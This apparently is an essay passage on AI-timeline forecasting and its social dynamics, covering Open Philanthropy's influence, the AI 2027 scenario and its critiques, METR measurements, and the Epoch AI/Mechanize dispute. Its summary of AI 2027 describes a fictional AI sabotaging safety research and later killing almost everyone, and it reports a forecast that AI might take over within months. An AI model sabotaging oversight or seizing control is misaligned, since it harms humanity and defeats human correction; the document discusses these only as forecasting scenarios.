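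Applicants may also guess what the funder wants to hear. Yudkowsky thought that grantees implicitly knew "where their bread is buttered", though he could not say how much of the effect came from this rather than from the choice of grantees. The former CHAI researcher remembered Open Philanthropy working hard to prevent grantees from conforming. When he asked a staff member for an opinion, the person refused in case grantees adapted their views to it. He found this frustrating, and argued that his colleagues were too opinionated to copy a funder. He conceded that researchers might have conformed anyway. But he thought people deferred to Open Philanthropy mainly because they respected its thinking, much as rationalists defer to Yudkowsky.

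When staff keep their views private, applicants can't copy them as easily, but they may still guess at them from whatever is public. Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers or close partners. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this, because they feared it would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. Taylor had suspected that secrecy protected weak arguments for early AGI. If this recollection is accurate, secrecy also made an influential circle seem less concerned about short timelines than it was. The account is hard to check because it is anonymous and the event was confidential.

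Yudkowsky cited Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest as proof that people could guess what the funder wanted. The contest sought essays that might change Open Philanthropy's mind, and according to Yudkowsky all the money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. A commenter on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* worried that the result would make the funder look as if it was becoming less concerned just as the problem grew urgent. In the later dispute, a defender of Open Philanthropy said that it would not have run the contest if the FTX Future Fund had not started one and then collapsed, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not seemed excited by the entries.

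Yudkowsky also suspected that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, had given unduly cautious forecasts because they sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted them. In 2022 superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050. Cotra had predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. If the forecasters had been trying to agree with Open Philanthropy, they should have given much higher numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that they had guessed it wanted disagreement in a safe direction. His opponent replied that one could just as easily imagine a funder wanting forecasters who were more alarmed than itself, so that it would look moderate. Yudkowsky conceded that he should take more seriously the possibility that the superforecasters had simply been honest and bad at predicting AI.

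Independent money can relieve this kind of pressure. Yudkowsky, in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, describes a personal gift of cryptocurrency that was partly meant to give him enough savings to speak his mind or change it. He had already done so without such savings in 2001, when he realised that making AI safe might be a problem in itself and told his institute's main donor, who had been supporting it on a different premise.

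### The withdrawals of 2024

Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund Open Philanthropy through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding what it called a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and to take on no new ones for the time being. It did not publish a list, but people who knew of the cuts mentioned work on wild animals, on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. Several projects connected with the rationalist community also lost support.

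Good Ventures said it wanted to limit itself to strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. Moskovitz added that besides spending money on each grant, he felt responsible for it and had to defend it. For example, he was not yet convinced that insects should take priority over chickens or pigs, and preferred to leave work on insects to a donor who felt strongly about it. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise and said that the field's heavy dependence on one donor was a structural risk.

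Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought this explanation was misleading. He said the funder had cut people off because of their associations. He also said that a group doing good work in an approved area could lose all its money if it also worked in a disfavoured one, and that others would learn to avoid those subjects without anyone telling them to. He doubted that Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo could still get a grant for the work they thought most important. Habryka had lost funding himself, and much of his list of people he thought the funder would turn down was guesswork about applications nobody had made.

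Moskovitz nevertheless accepted part of the charge. He wrote that, going by Habryka's knowledge of how people felt, his decisions had had a chilling effect, which he had not intended and would try to reduce. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, which critics had accused it of avoiding.

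This is unusually good evidence that a funder can discourage speech it never forbade, because the man who provides the money agreed that this had happened. But nothing in the dispute suggests that anyone lost a grant because of when they expected AGI. If Habryka's guesses were right, some of the people shut out were among those who expected AGI earliest, so the cuts would have made it harder for people with short timelines to get funding.

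### What later progress settles

AI has since improved much faster than most people expected in 2019 or 2020. One of Taylor's early defenders returned to her essay after six years and admitted having been far too pessimistic about what AI could do in practice. The defender wrote that the boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that most people underrated AI. In December 2025, Karnofsky said he now put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50%. Taylor's low opinion of the technical case for early AGI now looks much less justified, and Yudkowsky's complaint that 2050 was too late looks much stronger.

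A forecast of 2050 can still be defended, depending on what is being forecast. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or by 20% to 30% a year. That hasn't happened yet, and Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, still gave a median of about 2045 for it. Another commenter tried to score Yudkowsky's own record. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds, not very seriously, that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. The commenter reckoned that Yudkowsky would prove more accurate than Cotra if AI able to kill everyone arrived before 2037, and Cotra more accurate if it came later. Yudkowsky replied that he had never offered a competing forecast. He had told her that neither of them knew, and that if she insisted on a direction, her dates were too late.

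The accuracy of a forecast is weak evidence of why people believed it. A fundraiser who always says AGI is ten years away will be right if it arrives in ten years, but that won't show investors whether he was honest. Most of Cotra's error came from a barely researched guess about algorithms, and she could have made the same mistake at an organisation with no wealthy donor to please.

To find out whether money changed beliefs, someone would have to ask researchers for their timelines before they applied for grants and again a year later, then compare those who got the money with similar applicants who did not. In 2019, Alexander proposed a simpler approach, surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Neither Taylor nor Yudkowsky had either kind of data, nor did the people who answered them.

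## AI 2027 and its critics

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people respondents named most often in the 2022 survey, is among the very few in the AI safety community who have left a record of when and why their timelines changed. He worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that he left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He then founded a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, which published its first scenario in April 2025.

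### What the scenario described

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025 companies sell AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 OpenBrain is making progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. Early in 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models. Over the rest of that year OpenBrain's AI goes from automating the company's programming to beating the best humans at every mental task. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

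In the ending the authors thought more likely, the committee carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a delay of a few months gives the developers enough time to build an AI that shares their goals. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team had tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment so quickly, but could not make the politics realistic.

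The authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wanted the broad outline to be right and accepted that most of the details would be wrong. Lifland, for example, thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that an AI would have the particular goals they gave it in the scenario. Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the drafts, and Lifland credits him with much of the scenario's success.

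### The year in the title

When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The authors called 2027 their *mode*, the single most likely year. A mode can come well before a median. For example, someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030.

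The team started its first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. He moved to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument Lifland was developing with another forecaster. Lifland told AXRP that by then, shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a great deal of work, so they left the dates unchanged. In November 2025, seven months after publication, they added a note about the mode and the later medians to the top of the website. They have since said that they did not report their old medians very prominently.

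In the December 2025 thread about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky wrote that the title "AI 2027" sacrificed credibility "on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before launch. Kokotajlo remembered arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but when he looked up the survey the team had used to choose a name, he found that this had been his third choice, behind "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". "What 2027 Looks Like" echoed "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast he had written in 2021 that had held up well. With hindsight, he thought that only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than the title they used, though someone pointed out that its proposed web address was superintelligence2027.com.

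### How the timeline model worked

*AI 2027* came with a numerical model alongside the story. One version of the model started from a measurement by METR, which gives AI systems programming and research tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR published the measurement in March 2025, about two weeks before *AI 2027*. The horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025).

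Lifland first projected the horizon forward, then estimated how long a horizon AI would need to do all of a company's programming. He also allowed for AI speeding up its own development. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. If the horizon is now one hour and every doubling takes six months, it reaches about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, after ten doublings and five years. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes only 90% as long as the last, the horizon gets there in 39 months. It becomes infinite after five years, because infinitely many doublings fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 60, months. If each takes 99% as long, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 years. The starting horizon doesn't affect this date, so on the same curve an AI that could manage only one second of work today would reach an infinite horizon on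 the same day as one that could manage an hour.

Lifland gave this accelerating curve a weight of 45%, steady doubling 45% and a slowing curve 10%. He argued that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, and that steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon. He also thought going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. But he gave steady doubling equal weight because he wasn't sure the data supported acceleration and other people disagreed with him.

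The interviewer, Daniel Filan, who then worked at METR, raised a problem with the unit itself. METR's human times come from people who finished the task, so a task that only one person in 10,000 can do counts as an hour's work if that person does it in an hour.

The other version of the model forecast when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added time for the gaps between doing well on a test and doing the job. The two versions gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman programmer. Lifland's own estimate was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or leave something out.

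Kokotajlo had chosen 2027 by early 2024, based on intuition rather than the team's later timeline forecast. He thought AI was already good at most things except long projects and might need only some more training on those. Lifland described the forecast as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Its flaws are therefore a poor argument against 2027, though its results also supported that date less than readers might have thought.

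### Readers and the press

The scenario got more attention than Lifland had expected, at roughly the 90th percentile of his expectations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it. The Star ran a column on it in the week of publication, and by 15 April Kokotajlo and Lifland were explaining it to a national-security audience (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). Lifland thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon. He also thought the name had made people focus too much on one year, and he was disappointed that so few wrote good alternative scenarios.

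METR's chart gave the story a trend line that anyone could extend. Some people already thought the community was too excited about such forecasts. The head of PauseAI US complained on the EA Forum that timeline updates frightened newcomers and hardly ever changed what anyone should do, and that anybody who revised their strategy with every new model had a bad strategy. One reply was that forecasting models had given outsiders, including people in governments, something empirical to look at. The models also sometimes gave later dates than people at Bay Area house parties did. In a LessWrong thread on short timelines, a reader said it was hard to talk people out of believing that AGI was coming, because somebody who expects to die in two years struggles to stay calm.

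Not all of METR's data supported earlier dates. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by then, but it had not. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, roughly 50% faster than its historical rate, but without the large jumps he had thought possible. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt.

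Newspapers misreported the authors' shift to later dates that winter. AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the old mode (the most likely date) with a new median, which made the shift look larger than it was. Several also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's settings.

### titotal's critique and the reply

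In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long technical critique of the timeline model. It criticised, among other things, the authors' case for the accelerating curve, which rested partly on the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they release. titotal persuaded the authors that this gap was no reason to expect acceleration, and they dropped the argument. They also agreed that a graph they had shared on Twitter did not show a typical run of their model, and apologised.

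titotal found a further inconsistency between the two versions. The forecast of when AI would master RE-Bench did not fit the path that the other version implied for time horizons. The authors said it was plausible that they should leave RE-Bench out altogether. They conceded that they had guessed the highest score an AI could reach on it, but thought fitting a curve to a guess was better than fitting no curve.

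A reader named Peter Johnson had already pointed out other problems. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. He and titotal still disagree about whether such models are worth building, and Lifland said titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work. Lifland still gave acceleration a weight of 90% in the model that replaced the original in December 2025.

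titotal's best point concerns how much trust the numbers deserve. A model whose answer can move by years when someone changes one barely measurable setting mostly reports what its author already believed about that setting. Lifland accepts much of this. He told AXRP that the shape of the curve was very hard to set, and that people disagree wildly about how capable an AI would have to be to replace programmers.

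### "Consider chilling out in 2028"

Other critics thought no model would resolve the disagreement, because the belief met an emotional need. In the LessWrong post "Consider chilling out in 2028", also from 2025, a writer called Valentine suggested that distress might be causing some of the community's talk of doom. If the world looked much the same at the start of 2028, he wanted people to stop and consider whether they had been confused. He asked them to say in advance what they would expect to see if he was right.

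Many readers objected to the date. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that about 80% of recorded forecasts were consistent with an uneventful 2028. Valentine answered that he had not known this, because almost everything he heard was about the next few years.

The objector agreed that very short timelines get more than their share of coverage, but thought there was a decent reason for it: if AGI is coming soon, people have to act now. Someone else replied that the forecasts spread because a frightening date is more exciting to pass on than a distant one, not because people need to act, and that this excitement would produce the right amount of attention only by luck. Valentine's surprise supports that reply, since he had been part of the community for years and had still mistaken its most prominent forecasts for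 its typical ones.

A few readers tried to say what would change their minds. One expected growth in computing power to slow sharply by about 2030 unless transformative AI had arrived, and proposed 2032 or 2034 as a better time to reassess. Another would look in 2027 or 2028 for signs that companies were no longer willing to build much larger data centres. A third pointed out that if 2028 passed without dramatic advances in AI, that would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any about whether it will be dangerous. When asked whether the authors had really thought the timeline was that short, Kokotajlo said that he had, and that he now put the 50% point at the end of 2028.

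### Revisions in both directions

The medians that AI Futures Project has published go back much further than the scenario.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland assumed that AI safety attracts people with short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland was probably responding to GPT-4, and perhaps to Cotra's update |
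| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland had spent time around people with shorter timelines |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The "benchmarks and gaps" argument (Kokotajlo); the model's results (Lifland) |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | A conversation with Greenblatt (Kokotajlo); corrections and slower programmers (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario (Kokotajlo); a new model (Lifland) |

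Forecast dates then started to move earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) introduced a method that relied less on time horizons. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above their normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of three and a half months,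 which would put it in late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

He was struck that methods based on programming speed, company revenue and time horizons all gave him about the same date, and this made him more confident. The agreement was probably weak evidence, since he had guessed the settings for all three. The August update concedes that the authors may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland saw some results before choosing his numbers.

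The team also checked the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. The early 2026 section on programming had proved largely accurate, and Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted. But China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading companies were less secure than OpenBrain. The scenario was furthest off on how much the public cared about AI, at least as measured by the survey they had picked.

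### November 2026

On 5 November METR published the results of three months spent inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the speedup in *AI 2027*. In August even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. Largely because of METR's report, which was the most important single reason, all of them now expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

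The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said the same week that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. He attributed the change to three months of debates and to AI's rapid progress in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and cited METR's report as evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development. But in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work, because current models can't learn as people do.

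By 19 November the story had reached the defence press, where *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive the next year. Not everyone had shortened their forecasts that much. At the end of the month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) recorded Kokotajlo giving more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Ege Erdil gave about 20%.

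Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings but then grew uneasy. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argued that faster AI research at one company does not show whether AI can master fields where data are hard to collect. He also suspected that Anthropic had given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

Tadepalli's strongest evidence is about how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported working up to 12 times as fast. By his calculation, even a speed-up of seven times would mean that the company should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's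 researchers were choosing between the newest AI and an older model, not between AI and none, but it still suggests that answers depend heavily on how the question is put.

### Evidence or other people

The table shows both influences. Lifland attributes part of his shift in mid-2024 to the people around him, a rare admission. A year later, he and Kokotajlo moved to later dates because progress was slower than they had expected, even though their scenario had made them famous for an early one. Deference can also lengthen timelines. Kokotajlo's August estimate would have been about six months earlier if he had not trusted two colleagues with longer timelines.

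November is harder to interpret because so many people changed their views within days of one another. An information cascade would produce this pattern, but so would everybody reading the same report and finding it convincing. Even in that case, their agreement would add little evidence beyond the report. Paul Christiano, another of the people respondents named most often in 2022, said that month that AI might take over within six to twelve months. Anyone who still follows him or Kokotajlo had a reason to change their view without reading METR's report. Patel wrote much of his essay with the help of Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he formed his view in contact with people who already held it. His reasons could still be right, and he set them out so that others could check them.

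A big jump can be reasonable. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that AI is speeding up its own development very quickly, and thinks METR's result is 40% likely if so and 4% likely if not. After seeing the result, they should raise the 10% to about 53%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was more puzzled by the timing, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same acceleration for months and he thought people should have changed their views then. In defence of those who waited, companies have more reason to exaggerate than an outside evaluator does. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now going too far, and put the chance that AI would replace human AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

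Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If timelines respond to evidence, disappointing results should lengthen them about as readily as impressive ones shorten them. *AI 2027* has a public record from 2025 that counts against this criticism, but most others who changed their timelines in November have nothing comparable.

Separating the two explanations would require forecasters to record their predicted dates before METR's report, then again after reading it but before hearing what anyone else had concluded. They would also have to say which of their assumptions had changed. The AI Futures Project comes closest, with detailed forecasts from August and November, but its forecasters discuss their predictions with one another. If METR lowers its estimate, there will be another chance to test the explanations, because those who moved because of the report should move back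 without waiting to see what Kokotajlo does.

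## Epoch AI, Mechanize and colleagues who expected slower progress

Ege Erdil, who disagreed with Kokotajlo in the November 2026 debate, used to work at Epoch AI, the research group that had explained and assessed Cotra's forecast. Several researchers there took transformative AI as seriously as anyone in the community, but expected it later and worried about it less. In April 2025 three of them founded Mechanize, a company to speed up the automation of work, and many people in the community were furious. Critics thought the founders had abused their trust. Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, compared some of the reaction to cult behaviour.

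### What Epoch AI does and who pays for it

Epoch's seven founding members introduced the group in a 2022 post, *Announcing Epoch*. They planned to study trends in machine learning and forecast the development of transformative AI. Epoch now tracks AI models, chips and data centres, and tests new models. People with very different views use its data. Kokotajlo's team relied heavily on it for *AI 2027*, although Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, disagreed with their outlook.

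Most of Epoch AI's money came from Open Philanthropy, which had given about $13.3 million by March 2025, according to Epoch's *Funders*. AI companies also paid for some projects. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch told contributors about OpenAI's role only if they asked, which Sevilla later called a mistake.

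Seven weeks after the new company's launch, Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that staff were split on whether advancing AI would benefit society, and that Epoch was "decidedly neutral". Many people had mistakenly assumed that Epoch was a safety organisation, because it was funded by AI safety money and recruited on the EA Forum. Sevilla had started it partly to learn about the risks of AI, and had become more sceptical of them as he learned more.

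### Why some of its researchers expected a slower path

In April 2025 Erdil told Patel that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch, expected this by around 2040.

Besiroglu based his argument on computing power. Over about ten years, the computation used to train the largest models had grown tenfold nine or ten times, and AI had gained roughly three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning about subjects such as mathematics and code. That is about one ability for every three tenfold increases. Besiroglu thought there was room for only three or four more such increases before AI took up a sizeable share of the world's output. At the old rate, AI would gain one more major ability, but he thought it might lack several, including staying coherent on long projects and acting independently.

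The result depends on how one counts the breakthroughs still needed. If staying coherent and acting independently are the same ability, one more breakthrough might be enough, and at a rate of one every three years it would arrive around 2028. Patel also objected that teaching models to reason had taken little extra computation, so teaching them to act might take just as little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only because years of work came before it.

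Erdil thought people underestimated how complicated jobs are. An AI that can book a flight still can't replace a travel agent, because travel agents spend most of the day on other things. He also pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude played Pokémon and got stuck in a cave for 48 hours, even though it could give a stuck player decent advice.

Both men also doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that all other changes follow from it. Besiroglu compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well as engines. Both men still expected AI to make the economy grow explosively, so they disagreed with their colleagues mainly about when and how AI would transform the world.

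Epoch's staff disagreed with one another too. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15. Barnett gave a later date in the argument about Open Philanthropy, but he was answering a stricter question there.

### The founding of Mechanize

In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) described a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn jobs by trial and error. They measured the market by what people earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They thought full automation could bring abundance, and they wanted that abundance "as soon as possible". Patel was an investor, and disclosed this when he interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu the same month.

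People who expected to wait until the 2040s could still have reasons to start such a company. If AI lacks abilities because nobody has built the right training environments, they can make money by building them. And if AI is unlikely to escape human control, slowing it down mostly delays the benefits.

*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported within a week that the plan to replace all human workers was unpopular well beyond the AI safety community. Some critics had admired the founders. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said he had "huge respect" for their work at Epoch and was sad to see the company, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*.

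### Forecasts, values and trust

Critics mostly brought up the founders' timelines to explain the founders' motives. One person who listened to the whole interview with Patel found many of the points excellent, but thought they came nowhere near justifying an estimate of 25 years or more until AGI. This person suspected that the founders had convinced themselves AGI was far off so that they could work on something exciting. Taylor had made the same kind of accusation in 2019 against people with short timelines. The explanation is weak here because the founders were sceptical of the standard arguments for AI risk long before they had a company that could benefit from that scepticism.

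The dispute about values centred on Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch but supported faster AI development. He wrote that he "selfishly" wanted himself, his friends and his family to benefit, and that it might matter a great deal to his older relatives whether the benefits came in ten years or twenty. He said he would refuse to wait 100 years even if the delay cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then, though he did not think anyone faced this choice.

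Two people could accept both of those percentages and still disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile. If only people alive today count, a century's delay is hard to justify, because nearly all of them would miss the benefits of AI. Lowering the risk by 14 percentage points could easily be worth the wait if future generations count equally. Some forum members thought Sevilla had abandoned the impartiality expected of effective altruists. Others replied that few effective altruists claim to care about strangers as much as their own families, and that nobody would have minded if Sevilla had been more worried about AI.

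The harshest complaints were about trust. An activist who wants to halt AI development publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". A forum member said Barnett had taken safety funding from people who wanted to slow AI down and was now allegedly using the results to speed it up. After someone objected, the forum member corrected the claim about the funders, saying they had wanted to understand trends in AI to make it safer.

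Barnett answered that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that he knew of no misused charitable money. He said the company did not plan on "meaningfully" using benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that had paid him included nothing about slowing AI down. He thought it absurd that an employee should owe permanent loyalty to a former employer's donors. One critic objected that "meaningfully" left a lot open to interpretation, but gave no evidence that Mechanize had used Epoch's work.

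Sevilla wrote that Epoch was "not a company incubator", but that staff would naturally sometimes leave to pursue their own ideas. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start the safety group Apollo Research. Epoch might negotiate a fair price if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there.

Some critics made a more careful argument, which did not depend on a duty of permanent loyalty or on misused data. One forum member imagined a young lawyer who spends several years at an environmental charity, which trains her and makes her reputation, then goes straight to a timber company for much more money. Many people would think badly of her even if she took no documents with her. The forum member would still probably not have blamed Barnett, who, unlike a lawyer who had hidden her liking for logging, had spent more than two years arguing publicly and at length against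 slowing AI down.

Another critic worried about the effect on other organisations. A forecasting group does better work if it hires people who disagree, and people share information with it more freely if they don't expect its staff to use it to speed up AI. If sceptics leave and use what they learned to speed up AI, funders have a reason to avoid sceptics. Forum members soon debated whether organisations should hire people who share their values. One thought the community should simply have found out what Epoch's values were.

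### The sale to Google

Some defenders thought the fuss was excessive because start-ups with grand ambitions usually fail, but Mechanize did not fail. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reported in August that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion to improve its AI's programming. By 12 September Google had completed a deal to hire Mechanize staff, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Google DeepMind since August, and Erdil works there too.

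At the launch, Barnett had said that AI's main value would come from broad automation, not from "geniuses in a data center". One investor had defended the company on the same grounds. But programming is also the skill AI companies most need if they want AI to do their research. The critics who expected Mechanize to help a frontier company were therefore right, though a price doesn't show how much that help will speed up AI progress.

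### The case for separate intellectual scenes

After the launch, a writer on LessWrong praised Epoch for creating its own intellectual culture. The writer found people's views on AGI "suspiciously correlated", as if they had spread through friends and popular essays. A separate scene with its own leading thinkers, meeting places and assumptions protects its members from pressure to defer to outsiders who don't share those assumptions. They can work out what follows from an unpopular idea without defending it in every conversation.

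A separate group could also interrupt an information cascade by reaching its own answer before hearing anyone else's, which adds new information. But it can also develop its own cascade. One commenter, recalling a conversation with Sevilla some years before, said people at Epoch reacted to short timelines with something like disgust. Someone from the group disagreed and said he had shortened his own timelines. Erdil's and Barnett's timelines also differed by about 20 years, which suggests that Epoch didn't impose a date on its staff.

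Another reader found it hard to respect an organisation "so obviously wrong about the most important factors of their chosen topic", and could forgive a celebrity for having very long timelines, but not an AI research centre. It is reasonable to trust forecasters less once their forecasts have proved wrong, but in April 2025 nobody knew who was right. People who expect to lose respect for having long timelines also have a reason not to share them.

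The disrespect was mutual. A forum member who largely agreed with Barnett and Erdil thought they spent the last hour or so of their podcast close to openly mocking the traditional arguments for AI risk.

### Arguing against near-term AGI on the forums

Outside Epoch, people who doubted that AGI was near had no such group around them. In *Yarrow's Quick takes*, a running series of short forum posts, Bouchard (2023) wrote in April 2025 of feeling "disappointed, disturbed, and alienated" that AGI had come to dominate effective altruism. Bouchard had liked the movement as it was around 2015, when global poverty came first and AGI was marginal. In the same post, Bouchard complained about sexual harassment, racism and jargon, so disagreement about timelines was only part of the reason for the disillusionment. One person who supported the movement's turn to AI replied that Bouchard's voice was really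 important and hoped to keep hearing it.

In June 2026 Bouchard offered to bet small sums for charity against rapid progress. Another member was willing to bet $20 that Anthropic's revenue would reach an annual rate of $200 billion by June 2027, and gave this a 60% to 70% chance. Someone else suggested betting against Nvidia's shares instead, and a third person recommended LessWrong, where Bouchard had closed an account years before. By late July the two sides were still working out the terms.

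Another forum writer said that believers in near-term AGI assume anyone who disagrees hasn't studied the arguments, reasons badly, is evil, or is too frightened to face the truth. The writer admitted this was an impression from several years of conversations. A reader who worked in AI safety outside effective altruism had mostly met people who were cautious and open about their uncertainty, and the writer agreed that the description didn't apply to them.

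### Erdil in November 2026

Patel had expected a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, but found they agreed on much more than he had thought. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep finding better ways to do AI research with a fixed supply of chips and data. If it could, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance within three years. That was the main reason he gave only about a 20% chance, far below Kokotajlo's figure, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

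Erdil's median for full automation was now 2040. In April 2025 he had given 2045 for remote work alone, so his forecast had moved at least five years earlier. He had also said in April that AI was still very far from being able to play a generic new game from Steam, an online games shop. He now expected that in 2027 AI would beat any game sold there and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Besiroglu had said in 2025 that an AI finishing an unfamiliar game would change his mind substantially.

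He still thought it was too early to pause AI development, but both men thought the situation was serious enough that the world needed a workable plan.

### Whether late dates carried a penalty

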